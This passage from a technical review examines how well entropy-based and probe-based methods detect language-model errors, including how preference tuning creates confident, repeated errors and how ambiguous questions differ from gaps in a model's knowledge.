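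In the main experiments, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the AUROC in 440 (57%) of the 768 combinations of model, dataset, prompt, grading method and detector. If the prompting made no difference, the AUROC would be expected to fall in about half of them, so the effect is common but far from universal.

The paper concludes that methods based on comparing samples hold up better, but its counts only partly support this. LLM-Check's Attention Score, which needs one pass, got worse in 41 of 96 cases. EigenScore got worse in 48, and a method that checks samples for contradictions got worse in 56. These counts don't measure the size of each change, so average losses could rank the methods differently. The study also excluded trained probes, which might learn a signal that fixed formulas miss.

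### Probing a reasoning model's intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and try another approach before they finish. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. They split the reasoning wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. For each part, Gemini 2.0 Flash found and graded the answer, and the probe read the last layer's hidden state at the end.

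They tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The probes were small neural networks, although a linear probe was often enough. The table gives AUROCs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME, from easiest to hardest) and on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
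| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics did poorly on logic, where even the probe trained on logic reached only 0.67. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On AIME, the three probes had expected calibration errors between 0.25 and 0.31, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. A probe trained on easier problems probably overestimates how often answers to harder ones are right.

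The AUROCs reflect both how well a probe recognises hard problems and how well it tells right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem. Deciding when to stop reasoning requires the second ability, but a probe could score well with only the first. Zhang and colleagues report that stopping once the probe's confidence was high enough used up to 24% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy, which suggests that the signal is useful in practice. Comparing right and wrong answers only within the same problem would test the second ability more directly.

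The probe could also predict correctness before the model had written the answer. On MATH, its accuracy was 65% after the first tenth of a part and 69% halfway through, and it peaked at 79% near the end. Some of the early signal may come from previous attempts, because a later part often rechecks an answer the model has already given.

The researchers found a much weaker signal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens it. However, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.845 on MATH with the same model. The two tests used different problems and training data, but the higher score suggests that the weak signal may be partly due to the researchers' small training set or their decision to read only the last token.

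### Where to read a long chain of reasoning

The token position from which the hidden state is taken matters more in a long chain of reasoning than in a short answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS partway through their reasoning. Linear probes on a single token did little better than chance, but probes that learned to combine many tokens succeeded. The probes were predicting which option the model would choose, not whether it was right, so the results help locate the information but don't measure how well it reveals errors.

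*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives further evidence that the answer is present at only some tokens. The researchers copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run in which it answered directly. On average, only 17% of the copied states led Llama 3.1 8B to the answer, and only 28% led Qwen 2.5 7B to it.

These findings are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' success, since their probes read one token immediately after the model had stated an answer. A probe applied at an arbitrary point in the reasoning would probably need to combine several tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) combines only the most recent sentences when predicting whether a model has settled on an answer, because averaging over all the reasoning so far would mix early steps with late ones.

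### Entropy over program behaviour

Computer programs need a different way to group samples. A program that sorts a list and takes the last item does the same thing as one that finds the maximum directly, while changing one character can make a correct program fail. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) group sampled programs with symbolic execution, which analyses how a program behaves on whole classes of inputs. They then train SEPs on the entropy over these groups.

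The study used the small models Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. The SEPs were small neural networks that read three late layers, either before the model wrote any code or near the end of the program. They recovered the entropy labels with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.89. But on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, their scores' correlations with correctness were only −0.20, −0.48 and −0.42, whereas a perfect uncertainty score would have a strongly negative correlation.

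The paper doesn't report this correlation for sampled semantic entropy, so we can't tell how much accuracy the probes lost and how much their labels lacked to begin with. The study's strongest score, called P(True) in the paper, doesn't help, because it is the share of sampled programs that pass the unit tests. It already uses the information an uncertainty score is meant to predict.

Rakasi and colleagues then used the SEPs for self-correction. If a program's score was above a threshold, the model wrote a new one, up to five times, until the score was low enough. They compared this with rewriting programs until they passed the tests. Converting the reported percentages gives these numbers of solved problems:

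| Model | Test set (problems) | First program | Rewritten using SEP | Rewritten using tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HumanEval (31) | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | HumanEval (31) | 25 | 24 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | HumanEval (31) | 19 | 18 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | BigCodeBench (155) | 42 | 37 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | BigCodeBench (155) | 46 | 40 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | BigCodeBench (155) | 28 | 37 | 59 |

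The paper emphasises that SEP-guided rewriting made results worse in five of six cases. In two of those cases, the score fell by only one problem, and on BigCodeBench the total across the three models fell only from 116 to 114. The results are therefore stronger evidence that SEP-guided rewriting doesn't reliably help than that it does harm. Rewriting with tests always helped, but the same tests were used to decide when to stop and whether the result was correct, so this method could not lower the score.

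A score that detects errors can still be useless for this kind of correction. If the system rewrites a share *f* of programs, of which a share *a* were right, and a share *r* of the replacements are right, then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=f\,(r-a).$$

Suppose the system rewrites 30% of programs. If half of the originals were right but only 40% of the replacements are, accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. This can easily happen because the most uncertain problems are often those on which another attempt is also likely to fail. The replacements were also sampled randomly, whereas the original programs were generated by choosing the most probable token at each step.

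Scoring the prompt before writing any code didn't save time either. The system switched to a slower way of choosing tokens when the score was high, and problems took on average 1.9 to 10 times as long as with a plain answer. Accuracy fell in four of the six tests.

### Uncertainty after a web search

An agent that searches the web can be uncertain about what to search for, which results to trust and what to answer, but the next component in the system usually receives only the agent's choice. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible search queries. The entropy is 0.23 nats if their probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and 1.10 nats if they are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. An agent that picks the most probable query sends the same text to the search engine in both cases.

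To test whether hidden states preserve this uncertainty, they gave Qwen-1.5B questions from HotpotQA without the supporting passages. The model wrote a query, received titles and excerpts from a search service, and answered. The researchers ran this process 20 times per question, grouped the answers by meaning and labelled each question by its semantic entropy. They then trained classifiers to predict the label from what one run passed on:

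| Information passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a written description of uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and information from hidden states | 0.874 | 0.893 |

Hidden states therefore seem to carry much more information about how widely the agent's answers would vary than the answer itself does. But the answer-only classifier didn't receive the question or the search results, either of which might show that a question has many possible answers. HotpotQA's two-choice questions, which inflated probe scores in the tests by Seo and colleagues, could do the same here.

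The high accuracy figures should also be compared with a baseline. In the study's analysis of 600 questions, 77% to 82% of those at each difficulty level had high uncertainty. If the classifiers used similar labels, always predicting "uncertain" would be right about 79% of the time. That would match the classifier given a written description and beat the one given only the answer, but the hidden-state classifier would still be clearly better.

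The experiment does not measure whether the agent's answers are right. An entropy probe would probably miss a false claim that every search returned. Different search results may also make the answers vary even when the one the user sees is correct. Grading the final answers would show whether the hidden-state score can also detect errors, not just predict disagreement.

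## When preference tuning makes the sampled answers agree

Semantic entropy, and any probe trained to predict it, can flag an error only if the model's answers vary when the model is uncertain. Preference tuning can remove this variation, even on questions the model gets wrong. How often this happens differs greatly between models and depends on how researchers measure it.

### How tuning turns a preference into near-certainty

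Besides rewarding preferred answers, RLHF penalises a model for moving away from the version it started as, called the reference model. Training looks for the distribution over answers, π, that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*, the second term measures how far π has moved from the reference model's distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO has the same optimum.

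Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this optimum for a choice between two answers. If a share *p* of raters prefers *y* to *y*′, the odds of *y* become

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose the reference model finds both answers equally likely and 80% of raters prefer the first. With β = 0.1, the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become odds of about a million to one in the tuned model. Even a 60% majority gives odds of 58 to 1, or a probability of 0.983, so ten samples would all agree 84% of the time.

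Raters may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. If they can't check a date, for example, they may favour the answer that sounds more confident, and the formula makes that answer more likely whether or not its date is right.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, describe the same pressure during DPO training. For each pair of answers, let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, and its slope is −βσ(−βΔ). This slope is negative for every Δ, so if every pair has only one label, raising Δ always lowers the loss. Slocum and colleagues get a finite optimum because some of their raters choose the other answer, so raising Δ too far increases the loss.

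In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO for ten passes through the data and counted confident errors (wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95). There were already 1,630 after one pass. The count rose to 2,409 after eight passes and fell to 2,137 after ten, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

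### What identical answers do to the ranking

A single-cluster question is one whose sampled answers all fall into one group. Its semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Across such questions, correct and incorrect answers therefore all get the same score, and semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This result follows from the definitions, even when a paper reports it as an experimental finding.

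The effect on a whole dataset depends on which answers agree. Let *s*_r be the share of right answers that come from single-cluster questions, *s*_w the same share for wrong answers, and *A* the AUROC on the remaining questions. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=s_r(1-s_w)+\tfrac12 s_r s_w+(1-s_r)(1-s_w)A.$$

The first term counts pairs in which only the right answer has zero entropy, which the score ranks correctly. Pairs in which only the wrong answer has zero entropy add nothing, because the score ranks them incorrectly.

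Suppose *A* is 0.7. If 50% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones come from single-cluster questions, the overall AUROC is 0.73. If both shares are 40%, it is 0.57. Agreement among samples therefore does little harm when it occurs mostly on questions the model gets right. A high single-cluster rate is not in itself a failure, since a model that knew every answer would have a rate of 100%.

### Single-cluster rates before and after tuning

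Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured single-cluster rates on the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and compared models at different stages of training. Supervised tuning, which usually comes before preference tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. One of the models also went through RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

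| Model | Stage | Single-cluster rate | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | Fully tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | Supervised tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | Supervised tuning, then DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | Supervised tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
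| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | Supervised tuning, then DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The change in Qwen3 14B is far too large to be due to chance. But Qwen's developers haven't released a version that had only supervised tuning, so Liu can't tell which training stage caused it.

Liu concludes from the Zephyr models that DPO is the main cause, but the evidence is thin. The rates of 0%, 1.5% and 4.0% represent 0, 3 and 8 questions out of 200, and the mean number of groups fell by about as much during supervised tuning (0.65) as during DPO (0.62). In the Tulu 3 models, answers became slightly more varied after DPO and RLVR, and the final model's variety was statistically indistinguishable from the base model's.

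Both sets of models used β = 0.1, so the strength of the penalty can't explain the difference between them, but the preference data, the amount of training or the RLVR stage might. The rates are much lower than we would expect if training had reached the optimum that Slocum and colleagues describe, even allowing for questions on which raters have no clear preference. Among other tuned models, Liu found a rate of 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral's own tuned 7B model, the same as for the untuned Qwen3 14B.

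*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) offers some separate evidence against DPO. It compared ways of training Qwen3 4B on the same data and found that supervised tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. However, its DPO pairs for trivia questions contrasted the right answer with an empty string, so they taught the model to prefer answering over saying nothing rather than to prefer one answer over another. Training on people's preferences between two full answers could have a different effect.

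### Grouping, length and precision

For the main results, Liu groups answers by the pairs of adjacent characters they share, not by entailment. Liu merges two answers if their shared pairs make up at least 40% of the distinct pairs in the two answers combined. This measures wording more than meaning. "The seeds are poisonous" and "The seeds are not poisonous" share 88% of their character pairs, so the method would merge them, but it could separate two paraphrases that use different words.

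The single-cluster rate depends heavily on how the answers are clustered. On the same 200 questions, the tuned Qwen3 14B had a rate of 28.5% by character pairs, 6% to 9% by entailment (depending on the entailment model) and 71.5% by embedding similarity. Semantic entropy normally uses entailment, so the lowest figures are the most relevant to it. Liu doesn't give the base model's rate by entailment, so the size of the increase from tuning is unknown under that method.

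Ten answers from the base Qwen3 14B fell into 9.26 groups on average, with a mean entropy of 2.16 nats out of a possible 2.30. A score that is close to its maximum on nearly every question can't rank answers much better than one that is always zero. Liu reports no AUROC for semantic entropy on the base model, so the comparison shows that tuning reduced variety, but not that sampling found errors any better before tuning.

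Answers in the main experiments were limited to 40 tokens and averaged about 27 words, so many of them probably ended mid-sentence. When Liu raised the limit to 100 and then 200 tokens on 50 questions, the rate for Qwen3 14B fell from 32% to 10% and then 8%. The paper's abstract gives 33.5% at 200 tokens, but that figure is for Mistral 7B and comes from grouping answers by their embeddings.

Liu ran the models at 4-bit precision, which stores each weight in about four bits instead of the usual sixteen. Both versions of Qwen3 14B had the same precision, so it can't account for the gap between them, but it could affect the rates themselves. In a check on 30 questions, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Mistral 7B had the same rate at one grouping threshold but rates of 63% and 27% at another.

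### The signal left in token entropy

On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, 40% had a single cluster by character pairs. For these questions, Liu tested the average entropy of the next-token probabilities in one answer and found an AUROC of 0.603. This score needs no extra samples, but it is weak, and it comes from the model's output probabilities and not from a probe on hidden states. Liu tested no such probe. (The paper also uses token entropy to withhold answers to mathematics problems, where it works better.)

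On the other 60% of questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.587 and semantic entropy 0.572, so semantic entropy did poorly even when the answers varied. Its AUROC over all 790 questions was 0.548, which means that excluding the single-cluster questions raises it by only about two points. TruthfulQA seems to be hard for semantic entropy mainly for other reasons, such as misconceptions that the model repeats in most but not all of its samples.

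Working backwards from these figures with the earlier formula, we would expect the overall AUROC of 0.548 if about 42% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones came from single-cluster questions. If so, agreement was almost no evidence of correctness on this dataset, because an answer that the model repeated ten times was right about 57% of the time, compared with 53% for the rest.

The Zephyr results don't support Liu's explanation for the surviving signal. Liu argues that tuning suppresses differences between answers much more than uncertainty within an answer, but token entropy fell by 34% between the base model and the DPO model, while semantic entropy fell by only 13%.

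### Confident errors in tuned models

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about many obscure people, places and works. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the tuned models made between 560 and 2,061. Each tuned model made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as its base version, but these were still only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' errors.

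Part of the increase comes from the chat format. A chat model tends to answer in a sentence, and predictable words such as "was born in" raise the average token probability even if the model is guessing the place. To control for this, the researchers gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models:

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
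| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the effect. The weights do matter, since even without the chat format every tuned model made at least four times as many confident errors as its base model. The exact ratios are unreliable, though. Qwen3 8B goes from 92 confident errors to 924 in this experiment, but from 50 to 1,768 in the paper's main comparison.

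They then drew ten more samples for each of the tuned models' confident errors, and 68.4% of the errors recurred in all ten samples. This is likely under their settings, because they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. Whenever one token has a probability above 0.9, it is the only choice. Many answers with an average token probability of 0.95 will meet this condition at every step.

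The paper also reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. This drop is hard to accept as a general result, though if it were one, it would be the most direct evidence that tuning breaks the sampling method. Phillips and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA with seven mostly tuned models, including 0.85 for a tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of Huang and colleagues' five models. Perhaps the 0.51 applies only to the confident errors, which the researchers selected because they rarely vary.

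Huang and colleagues also looked at where in the model confidence appears. They applied the final layer's readout to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and measured the gap between the two highest logits. When Mistral 7B answered confidently, the gap stayed below 0.3 through the first 26 of 32 layers and passed 4 within the next few. The gap changed in nearly the same way for right and wrong answers, and the researchers conclude that hidden states contain no early warning of a confident error.

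That conclusion is too strong, because the logit lens detects only information that the final layer can already decode, while a trained probe can use information in other forms. Since confidence rises late, the earlier layers might preserve some uncertainty that is missing from the output, which a probe could use. Training a probe on each layer before and after tuning would test this.

### Probes on errors the model always repeats

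Tan and colleagues tested trained probes on self-consistent errors, which a model repeated in all 15 samples. For each of four tuned models on each of two datasets (TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ), they built one set of answers whose only errors were self-consistent and another whose only errors varied between samples. The two sets had matching numbers of right and wrong answers. The probe was a small neural network that took the hidden state at the answer's last token as input and learned from correctness labels.

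The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True), from one answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Correctness probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Correctness probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

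The probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, so some of the signal transfers between trivia and science. Scores on errors that varied across samples were higher, by 6 to 14 points within the same dataset and 8 to 18 points across datasets.

The researchers trained each of these probes only on the kind of error they tested it on, so the probes for self-consistent errors could specialise. A probe in use would lack this advantage. Its training data would ordinarily mix the two kinds, and it might learn mainly to recognise the easier one. Training a probe on both kinds and testing it on each separately would show how much this matters.

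The study doesn't show that preference tuning causes self-consistent errors, because it includes no base models. Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause. They mention misconceptions in the training data, which could also affect base models, and biases from supervised training.

### Adding a probe on a second model

Two models often make different mistakes. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues use this by giving the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, which processes them in one forward pass without writing anything. They train another probe on the verifier's hidden state and combine the two scores:

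$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The weight λ is the value between 0 and 1 that works best on a separate set of graded answers. If the first model always gives the same wrong date, its hidden state may look much as it does for a fact it has learned correctly. The verifier's hidden state can still reveal the error if the verifier has learned the right date or if the wrong one is unfamiliar to it.

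On familiar data, the combined score reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.93 on self-consistent errors. Its average was 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the first model's probe alone. The gain was larger on unfamiliar data, where the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

Some of this improvement comes simply from using a bigger model. The researchers tried several verifiers on SciQ answers from Qwen2.5 7B, whose own probe scored 0.825:

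| Verifier | Weight on the verifier (λ) | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the largest Qwen model as verifier, the best weight was 1, so the combined score didn't use the first model's hidden state. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model is better evidence that combining two models helps, because its probe was slightly worse than the first model's, yet combining them gained two points. Using the Qwen model of the same size gained only one point, perhaps because it shares more of the first model's mistakes. These differences are small and come from one dataset.

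A verifier also takes more computation than an ordinary probe. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model answers a 200-token prompt in 20 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter verifier needs about 6 trillion operations to process the prompt and answer, while generating ten more answers with the first model takes about 3 trillion if they reuse the computation already done for the prompt. The verifier will often still be faster because it can process all its tokens in parallel, but the system has to keep a second model in memory. If a 70-billion-parameter verifier is available, it may be simpler to use that model to answer the question.

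### Training a probe on collapsed samples

An SEP is trained on the entropy of the model's own samples, so it learns to predict low entropy even for wrong answers if the model repeats them consistently. Suppose that for each of 285 out of 1,000 training questions, a tuned model gives the same answer in every sample, and 40% of those answers are wrong. The SEP's training data then contains 114 wrong answers labeled "low". These labels are wrong if read as signs of correctness, but they measure entropy accurately, so drawing more samples or correcting for meanings the samples missed won't change them.

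The probe's output for these questions can still vary, and Phillips and colleagues suggest that such smoothing helps their student networks. But the probe can't learn from the labels which of the repeated answers are wrong.

Liu proposes, but doesn't test, taking the labels from the base model instead. We would sample ten answers from the base model, compute their semantic entropy, and train a probe to predict it from the tuned model's hidden states. If the base model gives a wrong date six times and the right one four times, the entropy is 0.67 nats, and the question can get the label "high" even though the tuned model always gives the wrong date.

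Labels taken from the base model could be wrong or hard to get. If tuning has taught the model to give the right date every time, the base model's label would cause a false alarm. If the base model already repeats a misconception, its entropy is also zero, so the label would miss the error. Base models also often write more than the answer, so the prompt would need worked examples to keep answers short, and an entailment model would have to group them. Many developers release only the tuned version of a model, so the base model may not be available.

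The base model's entropy is probably a better training label if it predicts the tuned model's errors better than the tuned model's own entropy does. A few hundred graded questions would be enough for a first test of this.

Correctness labels are still the more reliable remedy when reference answers are available. It makes sense to check that the training set includes enough repeated errors, since a model that makes few of them on trivia might make many on its users' questions.

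Developers who train their own models could also try to prevent the collapse. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy of the answers its own weight, α, separate from β, the weight on the penalty for leaving the reference model. Training then raises the raters' odds to the power 1/α instead of 1/β, so with α = 1 and a neutral reference model, an 80% preference stays at 80%. They report more varied answers and better calibration on multiple-choice questions, but quality suffered at high values of α, so intermediate values worked best.

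Huang and colleagues instead limit the gap that DPO can create between two answers, and tighten the limit when the reference model is uncertain. This reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the data but by only 2% after one, so it seems to protect mostly against excessive training. Neither study tests whether its method improves semantic entropy probes.

### Carrying a probe from base to tuned weights

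Developers might want to keep using a base model's probe after tuning instead of training a new one. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, provide the closest test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and asked it to label each one. Their probe used a single direction in the hidden states at one layer, the average for true statements minus the average for false ones:

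$$t=\bar h_{\text{true}}-\bar h_{\text{false}}$$

They trained the probe on five of six sets of statements and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each set. On the fully tuned model, the base model's probe averaged 93.2% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for a probe trained on the tuned model itself. The base model's probe ranged from 2.3 points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate. It worked equally well on a version that had only supervised tuning.

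This is good evidence that the direction separating true from false statements remains after tuning. It is weaker evidence that the direction can detect the model's own errors, because the model was judging short statements that someone else had written. The researchers also read the hidden state just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction may partly represent the word the model was about to write. When a model confidently gives a wrong answer of its own, its hidden states may not represent that answer as false.

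Preference tuning doesn't preserve every direction. Du and colleagues also extracted one linked to refusing requests. Adding the tuned model's refusal direction made the tuned model refuse all the harmless requests in a test, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The refusal direction may change so much because tuning is meant to change when a model refuses.

Preference tuning can change how much a model's sampled answers vary, so a semantic entropy probe (SEP) trained on the base model may predict the tuned model's entropy badly. But if the hidden states stay similar enough, the probe would still estimate how uncertain the model was before tuning, which might be more useful. It would then work much like a probe trained to predict the base model's semantic entropy from the tuned model's hidden states.

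Other studies compare probes across training stages, but with different targets. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained a new probe at each stage of OLMo 2 7B to recover information given in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised tuning and stayed level through DPO and RLVR. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), probes that predict which answer people prefer usually differed by less than three points between models with and without preference tuning. Both results suggest that preference tuning doesn't erase information from hidden states, but retraining the probe each time doesn't test whether one trained at an earlier stage still works.

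*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a classifier on the hidden states of LLaMA 2 7B Chat and reused it on a further fine-tuned copy of the model, where its accuracy rose from about 69% to 75%. Because the original was already a chat model, this result provides little evidence about reusing a base model's probe after tuning.

None of these studies tests an SEP, or a correctness probe that scores a model's own answers, before and after DPO or RLHF, and such a test is hard to find. The Zephyr and Tulu 3 models would suit one because their developers have released the weights from each stage. Researchers could train both kinds of probe after supervised tuning, apply them unchanged after DPO, and compare them with probes retrained on the new hidden states. Reporting results separately for errors that vary across samples and errors that the model always repeats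 would show whether tuning keeps the probes, as well as sampling, from detecting the repeated errors.

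## Telling an ambiguous question from a gap in knowledge

Suppose a model is asked "When did the war end?" and ten sampled answers give 1945 five times, 1918 three times and 1975 twice. It is then asked when a minor painter was born, a date it has never learned, and gives 1868 five times, 1871 three times and 1874 twice. Both sets of answers have a semantic entropy of 1.03 nats, but the system should ask which war the user means in the first case and look up the birth year or withhold the answer in the second.

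Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from the question having more than one right answer, and epistemic if it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More training could teach the model when a painter was born, but not which war a user means by "the war".

### Why entropy can't separate the two

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express the distinction as a formula. Let *p* be the model's distribution over meanings and *p*\* the distribution over right answers. The total uncertainty is then

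$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is zero when there is only one right answer. The epistemic part measures how far the model's distribution is from the true distribution.

Suppose users mean the first war 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%. The war question then has 1.03 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. If the painter was born in 1871, an answer the model gives with probability 0.3, the painter question has no aleatoric uncertainty and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats of epistemic uncertainty. The model's answers are split 50/30/20 in both cases, so a formula that uses only those shares gives both questions the same score.

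When a question has one right answer, high entropy implies a lack of knowledge. With three possible answers and an entropy of 1.03, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above about 0.51, so the epistemic uncertainty must be at least 0.67. High entropy no longer implies a lack of knowledge when a question may have several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that any distribution over *K* answers is then compatible with zero epistemic uncertainty, because the right distribution might be identical to it. It is also compatible with epistemic uncertainty of at least ln *K*, because the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability.

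An SEP learns from total disagreement, so both questions get the label "high". The proof doesn't cover hidden states, which could contain information that the answer distribution lacks. But training on these labels doesn't reward the probe for using that information to tell the questions apart.

### Predicting where a larger model would be confident

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, trained probes to make this distinction for individual tokens. In their example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. Nobody knows the true distribution of continuations for ordinary text, so they used a larger model's predictions as a substitute. They treated a small model's uncertainty about the next token as epistemic if the larger model was confident, and as aleatoric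 if the larger model was also unsure.

For LLaMA 7B, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on Wikipedia articles created after its training data ended, and keep the positions where its next-token entropy is between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats).
2. Run a larger LLaMA model on the same text. Label a position "epistemic" if the larger model's entropy is close to zero and "aleatoric" if it is also between 2 and 3 bits, and discard the rest.
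3. Balance the two classes, and make each preceding token equally common in both. Otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising tokens such as full stops, which many different words can follow.
4. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden state at a middle layer.

Because the small model's entropy is always in the same narrow range, it reveals little about the label. The best threshold on that entropy had an accuracy of only 54% to 55% for the LLaMA pairs. The probes, trained only on Wikipedia, had these AUROCs:

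| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The LLaMA probes transferred well to very different text, so they can't have relied only on patterns specific to Wikipedia. But discarding the intermediate cases made the task easier. When the researchers instead kept all positions and split them at 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to 75%.

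The method assumes that whatever the larger model is uncertain about is unknowable. This is wrong for the painter's birth year if neither model has learned it. Both models are then uncertain and the label is "aleatoric", although a good reference book could settle the question. A probe trained on such labels could lead a system to ask for clarification of a clear question. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the larger model's knowledge add noise to the labels. This noise is systematic, affecting obscure facts most. Using a large model that has learned more facts should reduce it.

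The "aleatoric" class is also much broader than ambiguous questions. After "Vänern is", the model might be choosing between "a" and "the", which doesn't indicate whether it is unsure of a fact. The probes may therefore have learned mostly to separate facts from phrasing. The questions about the war and the painter both involve uncertainty about a fact, so separating them could be harder. Results for tokens in running text don't show how well a probe would do it.

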